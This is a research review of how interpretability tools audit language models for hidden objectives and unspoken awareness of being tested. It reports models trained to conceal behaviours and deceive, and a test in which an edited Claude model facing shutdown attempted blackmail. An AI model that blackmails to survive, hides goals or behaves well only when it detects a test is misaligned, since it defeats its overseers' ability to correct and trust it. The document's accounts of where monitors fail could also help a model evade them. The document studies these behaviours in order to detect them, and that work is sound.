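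The agent, an Opus 4.6 model, received six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had internally represented while producing them. It could query its tool at any token. A language model scored the agent's verdict on each claim from 0 to 10, with half the points for the right answer and half for the quality of the evidence. The Jacobian lens did slightly better than the SAE on four claims and worse on one. On four of the six transcripts, it roughly matched the NLA, which takes far more computation to build. The other two transcripts are described below.

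| Transcript | Jacobian lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees a rule that rewards even numbers, and answers 42 when the user asks for an odd one | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| The model answers a despairing message in Russian, although the user wrote in English | 6.0 | 9.9 |

For the even number, one claim concerned whether the model registered that its answer had achieved a hidden goal, and whether it suspected a test. The lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the agent called this evidence weak and ambiguous. That seems fair, since the three words don't show what the reward was for or whether the model had obtained it.

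For the Russian answer, the disputed claim was that the model represented the user as Russian from the beginning, before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The lens gave no words related to Russia at those early positions, so the agent rejected the claim. It lost points because the answer key came from the NLA study, though it was right to reject the claim if the NLA's description was wrong. Nanda isn't sure whether the low scores come from the lens, how the agent used it, or the key.

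The key therefore favours the NLA, and another part of the design put the lens at a disadvantage. The agent was instructed to give more credence to ideas that appear in several layers, but it could not check for this because the tool returned a list from only one layer, to match the earlier study.

### Finding a behaviour without a list of claims

These tools help an agent much less when it has to discover the behaviour itself than when someone has already written down the claims, as in that experiment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

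An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The logit lens and SAEs made little difference for any type of model. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the model's internals. A helper model wrote many varied openings, the model under audit continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results.

Internal tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess it. On these models, five tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. When the models had learned from example conversations instead, the tools made almost no difference (34.4%, against 33.5% without them). This agent had only the model under audit, whereas Minder and colleagues compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning,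 so their results might have suggested a larger benefit.

Steering the model towards honesty lowered the auditing agent's success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues built the steering vector from the difference between honest and dishonest responses, and showed the agent a steered answer beside each ordinary one. The steered answers may have sounded candid without revealing anything, which would have encouraged the agent to drop correct suspicions. A vector built from prompts that had led to confessions did better, and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The name "honesty vector" was therefore a poor guide to whether steering with the vector would reveal a secret.

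Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools did well when judged by their output alone but didn't help the agent. The agent used them too little, failed to separate signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger agent might get more from the same output, so these success rates depend on both the tool and the agent.

The best method also depends on the kind of secret. *Activation Oracles* (2025) cites an earlier study of secret-keeping models in which the logit lens was the best internal method for two tasks, including a guessing game with a secret word, and SAEs were best for a task about the user's gender. The logit lens lists tokens, so it is unsurprising that it does well when the secret is a word. Activation oracles, which are copies of a model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation, did better than both methods on all the tasks. They were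 also among the stronger internal tools in *AuditBench*, but Barez and colleagues cite a later study in which the oracles gave auditing agents no clear benefit.

### Detecting silent awareness of a test

Many audits now have to consider whether the model detects that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it has detected the test could behave differently in use, and its output may not mention the test. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to score this detection. Their score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar".

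The score distinguishes groups of prompts reasonably well. When researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the average score fell on all 11 test suites, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher on average than real coding sessions, and ten scored higher than real conversations.

Single positions are harder to classify. Gurnee and colleagues compared the score with NLA descriptions at about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts. The NLA method had flagged 198 of these (0.2%) as silent awareness. The AUC was 0.853 on a sample that included all the flagged positions. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches two thirds of the flagged positions also catches about 15% of the others. An auditor would then have to pick out about 130 flagged positions from among about 14,000 others.

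Agreement with an NLA also doesn't prove accuracy, because both methods read the same activations and could make the same mistakes. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) obtained a label from behaviour instead. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing fictional models that add the section sign, §, to an answer whenever they believe it is part of a test. They then trained the model to keep both the sign and any talk of testing out of its reasoning. The sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset they tried when the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, and became much more common on most datasets when the prompt stated that it was.

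Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations just before the model began reasoning. They built all the detectors on the original Qwen model, so the detectors had no information about what the sign meant. The table gives the median AUC over four datasets, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, with Anthropic's readout | 0.531 |
| Jacobian lens, best of 22 readouts | 0.717 |
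| Best of ten linear probes | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle, best readout | 0.632 |

Even these figures are somewhat inflated, since choosing the best of 22 readouts by their results on the same data favours readouts that did well by chance. The best lens readout's score also varied between datasets, from 0.821 on ordinary user conversations to 0.516 on one designed to trigger awareness of testing. On a third dataset, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a detector could do well there by recognising the format.

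The label is also weak because the sign follows exam-like questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test but only 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests, although the original Qwen model had fairly often responded to those requests by remarking that someone might be testing its intentions. A lens readout based on words like "fictional" might detect that kind of suspicion and still fail to predict the sign. The lens may therefore still detect some awareness of testing, but the results show that it can't be relied on for an individual conversation with this model.

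One vector in the study was the best for steering but no better than chance as a detector (median AUC 0.485), the reverse of directions that detect a concept without producing it. It came from contrasting prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that announce ordinary use. Adding it raised the rate of the sign on the harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered the rate to 0.2%. An auditor who had tested the vector only as a detector would have discarded it. The sign has no ordinary connection with testing, so it is hard to explain this effect as a mere preference for words about tests.

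### Removing awareness of a test

That explanation is harder to exclude in the best-known experiment on evaluation awareness. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company as an assistant with access to email. The model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down the same day. While it read them, the Jacobian lens listed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The last two words suggested that the model might be declining to blackmail the executive partly because it had recognised a test.

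To find out, the researchers chose 28 tokens that the lens had listed somewhere in six versions of the scenario, such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". They removed the lens vectors for these tokens at every position in the workspace layers and ran each version 30 times.

| | Ordinary model | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the situation was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

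If the edit made no difference, the probability that all 13 attempts would fall in the edited half is about 1 in 10,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But in most of the edited runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was at most one reason for its good behaviour.

Nanda objects that the edit may only stop the model from writing certain words. Lens vectors promote particular words, so removing the one for "fake" should make that word rarer whether or not the model has recognised the test. The fall from 71% to 3% is therefore weak evidence that awareness has gone. The missing words could also explain the blackmail, because the model's output depends on the reasoning it has already written, and it will continue differently if that reasoning includes "this is clearly a test".

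Nanda still expects some real effect, because the ordinary model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 of its 180 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the edited model's rate of 7%, there would be about four attempts in those runs on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. But the model may have failed to mention a test in those runs for reasons that also made blackmail less likely, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

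Several controls could help show whether the missing words or the changed activations explain the rise in blackmail. The most direct is to block the 28 tokens from the model's output and leave its activations alone. If blackmail rises just as much, the missing words explain the result. A researcher could also give the edited and unedited models the same written reasoning, up to the point of decision, and compare how likely each is to choose blackmail. Because the text is identical, any difference would have to come from the activations. A third control is to remove the vectors only while the model reads the emails, then let it write normally.

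The edit may also disrupt the model's judgement in general, since it removes 28 directions from dozens of layers at once. Gurnee and colleagues compared the edited runs only with unedited ones. Removing 28 equally active lens vectors for unrelated words, and matching the size of the change, would test for general disruption.

Another experiment in the same paper has a better comparison. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. After this training, the model was more honest even in tests without interruptions, and the lens listed more words such as "ethical" and "truth". Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for these words from both the trained and the original model. The scores below measure dishonesty from 0 to 1.

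| Test | Original model | Original, vectors removed | Trained model | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a bug that the agent had fabricated | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role with a hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bug, the edit made the trained model much less honest and left the original unchanged, so it doesn't make every model dishonest. On the hidden instruction, the trained model's score rose by 0.18, but the original's also rose by 0.10, so some of the trained model's rise may come from the same general damage. The comparison doesn't resolve the objection about words, because a model might need words like "truth" or "honestly" to write an open admission.

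### How far auditors can rely on these tools

Nanda considers the Jacobian lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them, and wants more data on its false alarms. This fits the evidence. The lens produced good leads in the model organisms and in the prompt injection case. But it did poorly as a detector for individual conversations, and the main experiment meant to confirm one of its leads lacks the necessary controls.

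In a comment on Nanda's review, a forum user reported a small test of whether a public lens for Qwen2.5-7B could detect when a model had followed a hint without reporting that it did. The lens had an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counts words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the user had set in advance, so the test doesn't show that the lens is worth using over text analysis alone. On control inputs without the hidden behaviour, the lens had an AUC of 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The user describes this as chance, but the interval excludes 0.5, so the lens may have had a slight tendency towards false alarms.

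Better lenses may reduce the noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which gives little weight to the kinds of activation that produce poor readings and filters out tokens that often appear for no good reason. It recovered intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than the original lens. That result doesn't establish that it gives fewer false alarms in audits, and a filter can't remove a word like "hiding" when the prompt has made it relevant.

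Even a cleaner list would not reveal everything. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all harmful plans pass through representations that the lens can read. A behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass them, as writing fluent Spanish seemed to do in the language swap on Sonnet 4.5. An empty list is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful for audits. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards present-day safety work partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text for some of its production monitoring, but Lindsey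 doesn't consider them reliable enough yet to be the main safeguard.

### Typical errors and how to catch them

Each reading fails in its own way, and the check has to suit the failure.

| Reading | Typical miss | Typical false alarm | Possible wrong verdict | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Concepts that later layers still have to translate into words, like "reward" in the bias-exploiting model | A word that the vector promotes directly but later layers cancel | "The model has no hidden objective" | Apply the Jacobian lens at the same position, then measure the actual change in output |
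| Jacobian lens | Rare triggers, automatic behaviour and concepts without a single-token name | A word that comes from the topic or the prompt, like "hiding" before there was anything to hide | "The model intends to deceive the user" | Count the same words in a baseline model and in innocent prompts on the same topic |
| SAE decomposition | Concepts that the vector removes, and anything the SAE fails to rebuild | Features that are active only because of the encoder's biases | "The refusal and sycophancy vectors contain the same concepts" | Encode a vector of zeros for comparison, encode both sets of examples separately, and steer with the features found |
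| Downstream measurement | Effects in contexts or outputs that nobody measured | An effect that other vectors of the same length also have, or that depends on an unused pathway | "The model uses this vector to carry out the task" | Compare with vectors for other tasks, use natural sizes and test on new prompts |
| Steered output | A secret that the model keeps even while steering makes it sound candid | A change in wording that looks like a change in what the model has recognised | "The model behaves well only because it knows about the test" | Forbid the words without changing the activations, or hold the written reasoning fixed |
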